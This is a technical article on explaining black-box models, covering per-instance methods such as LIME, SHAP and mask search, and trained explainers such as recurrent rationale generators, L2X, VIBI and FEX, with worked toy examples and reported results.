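# Training recurrent neural networks to generate explanations of a black-box model

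## Explaining one prediction at a time, and training a network to do it instead

A black-box model is a trained model that people can use without being able to follow how it turns inputs into outputs. In the strict sense, an outsider can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but has no access to its weights, internal activations, or gradients. Post-hoc explanation means explaining, after training and without changing the model, why it gave a particular output for a particular input. Someone who has been refused a loan may want such an explanation, and so may an engineer who suspects that the model has learned something wrong.

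Most explanation methods start from scratch for each prediction, running a search, drawing samples or fitting a small model around the input. The alternative is to train a second network, the generator, which takes an input and outputs an explanation in a single pass. Early generators for text were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one step at a time. Training a generator takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and afterwards the generator can produce explanations as fast as the model makes predictions.

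Suppose the black-box model $f$ is a sentiment model, which returns the probability that a review is positive. It gives "not good" 0.1, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.3 and an empty text 0.5.

An explanation of that 0.1 can take four forms. A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few words, offered as sufficient for the prediction. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) require the words to be few and readable, and the model to reach nearly the same prediction from them alone. "Not" is a weak rationale by that standard because $f$ returns 0.3 for it, so only the whole two-word review passes. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed, perhaps −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good". A counterfactual is a changed input that receives a different prediction. For example, removing "not" changes the prediction from 0.1 to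 0.9. The fourth form is ordinary text, such as "the review is negative because 'not' reverses 'good'". The standard per-instance methods produce the first three forms but not text.

### Starting again for every input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the inputs and outputs of $f$. LIME removes random subsets of the words, queries $f$ on each cut-down text and fits a linear model to the answers, with more weight on texts close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In the notation of Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, they solve

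$$\min_{a} \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(f(x_S) - a_0 - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(a)$$

where $S$ is the set of words left in, $x_S$ the text that remains, $\pi(S)$ the weight of that text and $\Omega$ a penalty that keeps the list of scores short.

With two words there are only four possible texts, so no sampling is needed. If we leave out the penalty and give the full review a weight of 1, each single word 1/2 and the empty text 1/4, the best linear fit scores "not" at −0.6 and "good" at 0. With four equal weights, the scores become −0.5 and +0.1. The scores therefore depend on weights that the user picks by rule of thumb. The equal-weight fit also misses $f$'s value by 0.15 on each of the four texts. No choice of weights removes the misfit, because "good" has only one coefficient, but adding it to an empty text raises the output by 0.4 and adding it after "not" lowers the output by 0.2.

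Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights from conditions on the scores. The scores must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. A single set of scores meets all three conditions, the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players:

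$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to compute by hand. The words are added one at a time, in every possible order, and the score of word $i$ is the average change in the output when it is added. If "not" is added first, the output moves from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. If it is added second, the output moves from 0.9 to 0.1, a change of −0.8. The average is −0.5. For "good" the two changes are +0.4 and −0.2, which average +0.1. The two scores sum to −0.4, the change from the empty text's 0.5 to the review's 0.1.

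KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, gets the same numbers out of LIME's regression by changing the weights. A text with $|S|$ of $M$ words left in gets the weight $(M-1)/\big(\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)\big)$. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full one, which forces the line through 0.5 and 0.1, and the two single-word texts settle the rest: −0.5 and +0.1 again. (The equal-weight fit gave the same scores, but that agreement is a peculiarity of two-word inputs.)

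A review of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, and every further word doubles the number. KernelSHAP therefore fits its regression to a sample of them, as *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) explains. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, since two runs on the same input can give different results. Sampling is also slow. With 5,000 samples per explanation, LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around 10 minutes to explain one from Inception, a large image network of the time.

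Mask optimisation replaces sampling with a directed search. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of an image whose removal destroys the model's confidence in a class $c$. A mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone, and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after the mask has blurred the rest:

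$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

For the two-word review, $c$ is "negative", with a score of 0.9, and each deleted word adds a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. Deleting "not" lowers the score to 0.1, for a total of 0.2 with the penalty. The total is 0.8 for deleting "good", 0.7 for deleting both words and 0.9 for deleting nothing, so the search selects "not".

Fong and Vedaldi also search for the smallest part of the input that preserves the score. In the toy case, the optimum keeps both words when the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.2 per word kept and neither when it is above 0.2, so no value of $\lambda$ makes keeping only "not" the single best choice. A later method, Extremal Perturbations, avoids this sensitivity to $\lambda$ by fixing the size of the mask in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. With the size fixed at one word, the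 optimum keeps "not".

Mask optimisation needs gradients of $f$, so it is not strictly a black-box method, although the title of Fong and Vedaldi's paper refers to black boxes. RISE, which averages the model's outputs over many random masks, needs no gradients. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 gradient steps per image and found that the plain objective rewards masks that exploit quirks of the network. One mask contained structured swirls along the rim of a cup, which lowered the score without marking any evidence. They had to add a smoothness penalty and random jitter to suppress these artefacts.

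The search for counterfactuals changes the input itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, have in mind the applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 rather than £30,000 would have secured the loan. Given an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

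The squared term pulls the output towards the target, and $d$ keeps the changed input close to the original. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and repeat until the output is close enough to $y'$. A single run can stop in a poor local minimum, so they start from several random points and treat the different endpoints as alternative explanations. Their optimiser, Adam, also uses gradients of $f$.

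The counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, college grades and an entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although that variable can only be 0 or 1. They then fixed race at 0 or 1 in separate runs and measured distance as the sum of absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This distance favours changing few features. The search then produced usable results, such as that one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. For the two Black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their score, which showed that the network relied on race.

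### Solving the problem once

These methods share a shape. Each has a candidate explanation $e$ (a list of coefficients, a mask, a changed input) and a loss $L(e; x, f)$ that measures how badly $e$ explains the output of $f$ on $x$. Per-instance optimisation solves, for every new $x$,

$$e^*(x) = \arg\min_{e} L(e; x, f)$$

A generator $g$ with parameters $\theta$ moves the minimisation into training:

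$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\; L\big(g_\theta(x, f(x)); x, f\big)$$

The search is now over the parameters of one network, and the loss is an average over the distribution $p(x)$ of inputs that the generator will receive. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this pair of problems in general form, for tasks from robot control to statistics. It also describes a second way to train the network, which is to compute good solutions $e^*(x)$ for a set of inputs with the slow method and fit the network to them. This second method suits an $L$ that takes a lot of computation to evaluate, but it works poorly when an input has several equally good solutions.

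Amortisation means doing a large computation once, upfront, so that many later queries can be answered quickly. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the phrase "amortized inference" for doing this with a probabilistic model. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted it with "memoryless" algorithms, which process each query as if it were the first, and gave evidence that people reuse their earlier inferences. The term spread through work on variational autoencoders, in which one network learns to infer the hidden causes of any data point. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, extended the term to explanation, applying it to a line of trained selectors that they date from 2017.

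The generator gives something up in the exchange. LIME or a mask search can query $f$ thousands of times about the input at hand. At run time the generator has only $x$ and $f(x)$, and has to rely on what its training taught it about $f$ in general. The amortisation gap is the loss that results:

$$\text{gap}(x) = L\big(g_\theta(x, f(x)); x, f\big) - \min_{e} L(e; x, f)$$

In the deletion problem above, a generator that deleted "good" would score 0.8, while the best mask scores 0.2, a gap of 0.6. Nobody can compute the true minimum for a large input, so in practice researchers compare the generator's score with that of the best explanation that per-instance optimisation finds. A poor optimiser makes the measured gap smaller than the true one.

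*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) defined the amortisation gap and separated it from the approximation gap, which remains even when the optimiser treats each input separately, because the permitted form of answer is too simple. The 0.15 by which the best equal-weight line misses $f$ is an error of this second kind, so training a generator better would not reduce it. In the paper's autoencoders with the simplest form of answer, the amortisation gap on handwritten digits was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability), about the same as the approximation gap of 1.43. On harder data, a simplified set of colour photographs, the amortisation gap was the larger of the two, at 37.47 nats compared with 14.75. A bigger inference network narrowed the amortisation gap, to 1.11 nats on the digits. These measurements used training data, so they exclude any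 further loss on new inputs.

A gap of zero guarantees only that the generator matches the optimiser on $L$. If $L$ rewards swirls on a cup, a perfectly trained generator will draw them, so fidelity (how well an explanation reflects what $f$ does) needs separate tests.

A trained explainer saves a lot of time per explanation. According to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), mask optimisation takes hundreds of forward and backward passes per explanation, while a trained mask network takes one forward pass. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), LIME explains 0.120 texts per second and a trained explainer 13.889, though the explainer needs access to the attention patterns inside $f$ and LIME does not. Training also takes time, which one image explainer in *Learn to Rank* (2026) makes up after roughly 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the slow method it replaces.

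Per-instance methods have become faster too, and some of the largest speed-ups for generators come from comparing them with older per-instance methods. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collects figures for a table of census records with 13 features. A standard SHAP estimate took 0.99 seconds with an error of 0.0021, and a trained explainer took 0.00015 seconds with an error of 0.007. An improved per-instance method took 0.0141 seconds and had the lowest error, 0.0019.

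*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) compared mask optimisation with a trained explainer on one frozen model, $f$. The model flags suspicious links in a changing network of contacts and passes five successive snapshots through a recurrent unit. The explainer is a small feedforward network that reads $f$'s internal representations. Mask optimisation took 178 milliseconds per flagged link, and the explainer took 0.66. On the main fidelity score, which measures whether explanations are both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, mask optimisation reached 0.383, the explainer 0.286 and random choice 0.201. The explainer's output changed much less when the input changed slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.913 against 0.538 for mask optimisation. The explainer was also better at identifying the snapshot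 that mattered, a task on which mask optimisation scored below chance.

A gradient calculation, which needs no training, scored 0.340 on the same fidelity measure in 1.79 milliseconds and also beat the trained explainer at identifying the snapshot. It is worth trying first when gradients are available. The case for a generator is stronger when they aren't, or when steadiness matters more than a few points of fidelity.

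### What recurrence contributes

The two optimisation problems place no restriction on the architecture of $g$. An RNN is a natural choice when the input or the explanation is a sequence. It keeps a hidden state, a vector $h_t$ that it updates at each step from the new element and the previous state:

$$h_t = r(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The same function $r$ applies at every step, so one network handles inputs of any length, and $h_t$ is its only record of what came before. Plain RNNs learn long-range connections badly, because the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. Gates reduce the problem. A gate is a vector $u_t$ of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous state, that decides how much of the old memory survives:

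$$s_t = u_t \odot s_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot c_t$$

where $s_t$ is the memory, $c_t$ the new candidate content and $\odot$ multiplication element by element. Where $u_t$ is close to 1, old content passes through almost unchanged. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works in this way, with a second gate that controls how much of the old state enters $c_t$. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell and has three gates: for what to erase, what to write and what to pass on as output.

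To write an explanation $e = (e_1, \dots, e_T)$, a sequence generator splits its probability into one conditional probability per step:

$$p(e \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, x)$$

The elements can be words of text, edits to the input, or decisions to keep (1) or drop (0) each word when selecting a rationale. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones, which matters when, for example, a review contains "great" twice and either occurrence would suffice. A generator that decides on each word independently, with probability one half, keeps both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. A generator with dependent choices can decide on the first at random and then do the opposite with the second, so that it keeps exactly one. Lei and colleagues added a dependent version of their generator for similar reasons, since independent choices cannot keep a phrase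 together or avoid picking the same word again.

A recurrent network can also produce explanations of varying length, because it can output a stop symbol, and it can run step by step. The work and memory per step stay constant however long the sequence has run, which suits sensor readings or logs that never end. Only networks that read in one direction have this advantage. Lei and colleagues' generator reads the text both forwards and backwards before it selects anything, so it needs the complete text first.

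Most sequence generation now uses transformers, which replace the RNN's hidden state with attention, a mechanism that gives direct access to all earlier positions. Both models use the same factorisation into conditional probabilities and the same loss, and both have the same amortisation gap, so results on how to train and test a generator often carry over between them. However, a standard transformer's memory of past positions grows with the sequence, while an RNN's state stays the same size.

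### Two meanings of "continuous"

People who want explanations to run continuously may want one of two things. The first is an explanation for every input as it arrives, from a model that stays fixed. Speed matters most here. *GRAIL* (2026) reports that an exact explanation of a single heartbeat in an electrocardiogram takes 17.9 seconds, and a heart at 60 beats a minute produces about 18 more beats in that time. A trained explainer cuts that time about a thousandfold. Explaining all 1,653 links in Nekka and colleagues' test set would take nearly five minutes at 178 milliseconds each, but takes about one second at 0.66 milliseconds each.

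The other is an explanation of a model that keeps changing, because its owners retrain it or it learns from new data. Speed doesn't help with that. Suppose an update leaves $f$ at 0.1 for "not good" and 0.5 for the empty text, but changes its output to 0.5 for "good" alone and 0.1 for "not" alone. The Shapley values are now −0.4 for "not" and 0 for "good", and KernelSHAP finds them because it queries the updated model. The generator receives the same text and the same 0.1, so it keeps returning −0.5 and +0.1 until somebody retrains it.

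## Training a recurrent generator to select the evidence

A rationale is the easiest explanation for a network to output, since it only has to mark each word as kept or dropped. In 2016, Lei and colleagues built a generator that does this with recurrent networks. It passes the kept words to another network, the predictor, which predicts a rating from those words alone. The two networks are trained on reviews and their ratings, without examples of good rationales. The generator learns to select useful words because the predictor does badly without them.

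### Reading the text and choosing words

The generator reads the text once in each direction:

$$\overrightarrow{h}_t = \overrightarrow{r}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_t = \overleftarrow{r}(x_t, \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$. The two states together describe the word in the context of the whole text, so "good" has different states in "not good" and in "good beer". An output layer turns the states into a number $a_t$, the logit, and then into the probability $p_t$ of keeping the word:

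$$a_t = w \cdot [\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(a_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_t}}$$

With independent selection, the generator tosses a biased coin for each word to decide whether to keep it. The selection is a string $z$ of ones (keep) and zeros (drop), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Each coin's bias depends on the full text, but the result of one toss doesn't affect the others.

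Recurrent selection adds a state $s_t$ that carries the earlier choices forward:

$$a_t = w \cdot [\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; s_{t-1}] + b, \qquad s_t = r_s\big([\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; z_t],\, s_{t-1}\big)$$

Both versions read the text with recurrent networks, and only the selection step differs.

The extra state lets the generator represent "either of two words, never both", as in the earlier example of a review that contains "great" twice. A generator that flips an independent coin for each word cannot do this. If it keeps the first word with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, it keeps both with probability $pq$, which is zero only if $p$ or $q$ is zero. In that case, it never keeps the corresponding word.

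This limits independent selection less than it appears to. Training minimises the expected loss, which is an average over selections and so cannot be lower than the loss of the best single selection. A generator therefore does best on a given text by putting all its probability on one selection with the lowest loss, and independent selection can do that too, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. The extra state matters more during training, while the generator is still sampling and independent selection often keeps both words or neither.

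### The cost of a selection

Lei and colleagues score a selection by how well the predictor does with it, plus two penalties:

$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \text{pred}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The squared error is the sufficiency loss, which encourages the generator to select words that lead to the rating $y$ on their own. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises each selected word. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases. In a ten-word text, keeping words 3, 4 and 5 takes two switches, while keeping 2, 5 and 8 takes six.

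Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. The length penalty for selecting 20 words is then 0.004 to 0.008, about as large as the mean squared error of their best recurrent predictor on full reviews (0.0087).

### Deriving the policy gradient

The predictor's parameters are easy to train, because the cost of a given selection changes smoothly with them. The generator, however, affects the cost only through sampled zeros and ones. A small change in a logit usually leaves the sample as it was, so backpropagation has no slope to follow. What does change smoothly is the probability of each selection:

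$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{cost}(z)] = \sum_z \text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p(z \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible selection, which is $2^{145}$ of them for a review of 145 words. To estimate it from samples, it has to become an average under $p$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{cost}(z)] = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

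This is the policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE or the score-function estimator. The cost enters only as a number, so nobody has to differentiate it with respect to the selection. For a coin with logit $a_t$, the derivative of the log-probability is $z_t - p_t$, and over the whole text

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x) = \sum_t (z_t - p_t)\, \nabla_\theta\, a_t$$

The formula holds for recurrent selection too. There $p_t$ depends on the choices already sampled, and backpropagation also runs through the states $s_t$.

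The sentiment model $f$ from the previous section can serve as the predictor for the review "not good". The cost is the squared distance between $f$'s outputs on the selected words and on the full text, plus 0.05 per selected word, with no penalty for switches. Both selection probabilities start at 0.5, so each of the four selections has probability 1/4 and $z_t - p_t$ is either +0.5 or −0.5.

| Selected words | Output of $f$ | Cost | Cost × (z − p) for "not" | Cost × (z − p) for "good" |
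|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.09 | +0.045 | −0.045 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.345 | +0.345 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| average | | 0.26 | −0.0825 | +0.0675 |

The averages in the last row are the gradients for the two logits. Gradient descent subtracts them from the logits, so the logit for "not" rises and the logit for "good" falls. With a step size of 1, the probability of keeping "not" rises from 0.5 to 0.521 and the probability of keeping "good" falls to 0.483. The expected cost falls from 0.26 to 0.249. Further steps lead the generator to keep only "not", which has a cost of 0.09.

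That outcome depends on the penalties. Selecting "not" alone gives the lowest total loss only when the penalty per word is between 0.04 and 0.12. Below that range, keeping both words gives the lowest loss, and above it, keeping neither does. Adding a penalty of 0.10 per switch, in the two-to-one ratio that Lei and colleagues used, raises the total loss for "not" alone to 0.19, and keeping both words again gives the lowest loss.

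The table also shows why policy gradients are noisy. If the generator draws a single sample and selects only "not", which has the lowest objective value of any selection, the entry is +0.045 and the update makes "not" less likely. The average update is correct only because the sample "good", which has a high objective value, produces a much larger update in the opposite direction.

Subtracting the average cost, 0.26, from each sample's cost as a baseline reduces the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate by about two thirds. The entry for the sample "not" becomes (0.09 − 0.26) × 0.5 = −0.085, which has the right sign. The average gradient stays at −0.0825 because $z_t - p_t$ averages to zero. Lei and colleagues suggest this kind of variance reduction to make their training more stable.

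### The beer-review test

Lei and colleagues tested the generator on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The reviews average 145 words. For 994 of them, human annotators had marked which aspect each sentence describes. Precision is the share of the words the generator selects that fall in sentences about the right aspect.

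The ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated (63.5% on average), because people who like how a beer looks tend to like how it smells. A model could therefore use words about smell to predict the appearance rating. To prevent this, the researchers chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings diverged more. They left out taste because its rating remained too strongly correlated with the overall score.

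The recurrent units had 200 states in each direction, and the selection state $s_t$ had 30. For comparison, the researchers trained an attention model, which also uses forward and backward recurrent networks but gives every word a weight instead of dropping any. They took the words it weighted most heavily, and also the strongest words and word pairs from a linear classifier. All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

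| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent selection | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Independent selection | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Linear classifier | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

Hard selection outperforms attention by 5 to 16 points. Adding a recurrent state, so that each selection depends on earlier ones, gains only another 0.9 to 1.5 points. On smell, the recurrent version generally learned faster than the version without this state, but their final results were close. This would make sense if dependent selections mainly help while the generator is still exploring.

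These figures measure agreement with human sentence labels, not fidelity to the model. For an appearance rating, even a selected "the" counts as correct if it is in a sentence about appearance. On the original reviews, where ratings for different aspects were correlated, a generator that correctly selected smell words the model had used to predict an appearance rating would have scored badly.

A further experiment used no such labels. The generator had to shorten questions from a technical help forum so that a search system could still find similar ones. Recurrent selection kept 11.6% of the words in the question body and scored 54.6 on ranking (mean average precision), compared with 53.0 for the full body and 60.0 for the title. Independent selection kept 9.7% of the words and scored 53.6.

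### When the model is already trained

Lei and colleagues train the predictor together with the generator and give it only the words the generator selects. The predictor therefore cannot use any other words, but the selected words explain its own predictions, not those of an existing model. To get such explanations, a bank that already has a loan model $f$ would have to replace it, and may lose accuracy.

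With $f$ frozen, training updates only the generator's parameters, and the target is $f$'s own output on the full text, including its mistakes, rather than the human rating. Unlike a jointly trained predictor, $f$ has not been trained on fragments, so its output on three isolated words may reflect how unusual the input is as much as what the words mean.

One way round the last problem is to train a third network, an approximator, to predict $f$'s output from the selected words. L2X works like this. Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan introduced it in 2018 in a paper that is also called *Learning to Explain* but is unrelated to the 2026 work on attention patterns. They want the $k$ words that share the most information with $f$'s output. Computing that quantity exactly is infeasible, but the approximator's score gives a lower bound on it, up to a constant, because no approximator can predict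 the output from the words better than the true conditional probabilities do. The generator and the approximator $q$ therefore train together on

$$\max_{\theta, \alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f_y(x)\, \log q_\alpha(y \mid v \odot x)\Big]$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to class $y$ and $v$ is the generator's selection. The only thing training needs from $f$ is its output on each full text, so $f$ can be a black box in the strict sense. The price is that the selected words are those from which a different network can recover $f$'s output, and $f$ may not use them in the same way. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the approximator as a surrogate for $f$ that L2X trains implicitly. A generator can also exploit it by choosing words that signal the class without being evidence for it (label leakage), a weakness that *TimeX++* (2024) attributes to information-based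 selection more generally.

### Making the selection differentiable

L2X avoids the policy gradient by replacing the hard choice with a soft one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, describe the method, which Maddison and colleagues discovered independently. To pick one of $d$ words with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_d$, add random noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to each $\log \pi_i$, with $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and take the largest. This gives exactly the right probabilities. The relaxation replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

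$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose "not" and "good" are equally likely and the random draws $u$ are 0.7 and 0.4. The noise terms are 1.03 and 0.09, so the hard choice is "not". At $\tau = 1$ the soft choice gives "not" a weight of 0.72 and "good" a weight of 0.28. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.9999 and 0.0001. The randomness now comes from $u$, which is drawn outside the network, and the weights are smooth functions of the generator's output, so ordinary backpropagation works.

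A low temperature makes the selections nearly hard, but it also makes the gradients tiny most of the time and occasionally very large. At $\tau = 1$ the slope of the weight on "not" is about 0.2 in this example, and it cannot exceed 0.25. At $\tau = 0.1$ the slope is 0.0008 here, but it would reach 2.5 if the two noisy scores were equal. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. L2X uses a fixed temperature of 0.1.

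To select $k$ words, L2X makes $k$ soft draws and keeps each word's largest weight across the draws. Two draws can land on the same word, so the result is at most $k$ words. With $k = 1$, the generator can represent "either, never both" without any recurrent state, because a single draw cannot pick two words. After training, the generator ranks the words in one pass, without sampling, and returns the top $k$.

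For text, L2X's generator is a convolutional network that combines information from short windows of words with a summary of the whole review. The first $f$ that Chen and colleagues explained was also convolutional and classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they gave $f$ only the ten selected words and blanked out the rest, its classification stayed the same for 90.8% of the test reviews. The other $f$ was an LSTM that combines words into sentences and sentences into a review. Its classification stayed the same in between 84% and 85% of cases when it was given only one selected sentence. These checks test $f$ itself, so they are better evidence than the approximator's accuracy would be.

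VIBI, the method in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019), also uses a recurrent generator for this kind of task. To explain an LSTM film-review classifier, it uses a bidirectional LSTM that reads the review and scores its words. The approximator is convolutional, but *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, a 2022 paper in which other researchers retested VIBI, reports that an LSTM approximator was more accurate on two of three text datasets. VIBI draws words independently, as L2X does, so the generator's recurrence is used to read the review but not to select words in sequence.

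VIBI adds a term to L2X's objective that rewards brief explanations, meaning ones that share little information with the input. Bang and colleagues illustrate the aim with two equally short selections, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking", the first of which is redundant. But the term they use in training compares the selection probabilities with a fixed distribution that does not depend on the text. If that distribution treats all positions alike, the term cannot penalize the first selection for its redundancy.

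Crowd workers guessed $f$'s prediction from five selected words, with "neutral" as a third option. They were right 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words, 35.6% with L2X's and 33.8% with LIME's. Bang and colleagues also found that, with five words, VIBI's approximator agreed with $f$ on 74.4% of reviews when it received the soft selection and on 65.7% when it received the hard one. With one sentence, the figures were 87.7% and 73.1%. L2X showed similar drops. The soft selection leaves small weights on the dropped words, and an approximator can learn to use them. Averaging may also explain part of the difference, since the soft figures combine 12 random draws and the hard ones use a single pass. A developer should report the hard figure because users see only the hard selection.

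### Policy gradients on a frozen model

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, go back to the policy gradient and apply it to a frozen $f$. Their explainer, FEX, needs neither an approximator nor a teacher, a slower explanation method whose outputs serve as training targets. It outputs a probability for each feature, samples masks with independent coins and queries $f$ on each masked input. A mask $m$ that keeps $K_m$ features earns the score

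$$c(m, x) = \frac{f(m \odot x)}{K_m}$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class under explanation. A small network predicts the average score for each input and serves as the baseline. FEX also uses a clipping rule from reinforcement learning (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can move the probabilities. Another term ties the explainer's average output for each class to $f$'s probability for that class, and without it the explainer could not separate "golden retriever" from "Siamese cat" in an image that contained both.

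Pan and colleagues intend the output probabilities to approximate an attribution, in which a feature's importance is the sum of the score $c$ over all masks that keep it, but the training objective does not quite produce this. For the class "negative", the masks of "not good" score 0.45 when both words are kept, 0.7 when only "not" is kept and 0.1 when only "good" is kept. The attribution is then 1.15 for "not" and 0.55 for "good", about two to one. But the expected score is highest when the generator always keeps "not" and never keeps "good", and the only counterweight is a bonus for randomness with a tiny weight of 0.00001. FEX's output is therefore better understood as a soft rationale than as a set of calibrated importance scores.

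All the experiments used transformers, with a vision transformer (ViT) for images and BERT for text, and the explainer had the same architecture as $f$. FEX took 7.0 seconds and 2.0 GB of memory to explain 1,000 image predictions. RISE, the random-mask method, took 260.2 seconds and 15.9 GB, and two gradient-based methods took about 312 seconds each. FastSHAP, another trained explainer, took 11.6 seconds and 1.2 GB.

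Pan and colleagues tested fidelity by masking image features in order of importance and recording how quickly $f$'s accuracy fell. When the most important features are masked first, a lower area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 0.322 for FEX, 0.365 for a method that uses the transformer's attention layers, 0.459 for FastSHAP, 0.504 for RISE and 0.635 for a random order. When the least important features are masked first, a higher area is better, and the scores were much closer, at 0.730 for FEX, 0.723 for RISE and 0.708 for FastSHAP.

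However, the best FEX explainer was trained on 1.3 million images, while FastSHAP was trained on 50,000. When trained on 50,000 images, FEX still did better than FastSHAP on the first test (0.357 to 0.459) but worse on the second (0.689 to 0.708). RISE had only 100 queries per image, and more queries would have made it more accurate but slower. On film reviews, FEX did better than RISE and two methods that use BERT's internals.

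Training on the full image set took about five hours on one A100 graphics processor. At the speeds above, FEX's total time, including training, falls below RISE's after roughly 71,000 explanations. Five sampled masks per image gave better results than one, and ten gave no further improvement.

None of this work used a recurrent network, but the same update can also train one, since it needs only samples from the generator and the gradient of their log-probability. Lei and colleagues' recurrent selector provides both. The speed figures would not apply to an RNN, because it has to process a text word by word.

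### Choosing between the two kinds of gradient

The policy gradient is unbiased, so averaging it over enough samples gives the true gradient of the loss for hard selections. Relaxations give the gradient of a slightly different problem, in which a word can be partly selected. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a toy task, which is to set the probability that a coin $b$ lands on 1 so as to minimise the expected value of $(b - 0.45)^2$. The coin should always land on 0, which gives a loss of 0.2025, compared with 0.3025 for 1. A relaxed coin can take the value 0.45, where the loss is zero, and the relaxed training settled on a coin that stays random. All the unbiased methods found the right answer. Lowering the temperature of the relaxation was enough to fix this small problem, but it made the gradients noisier.

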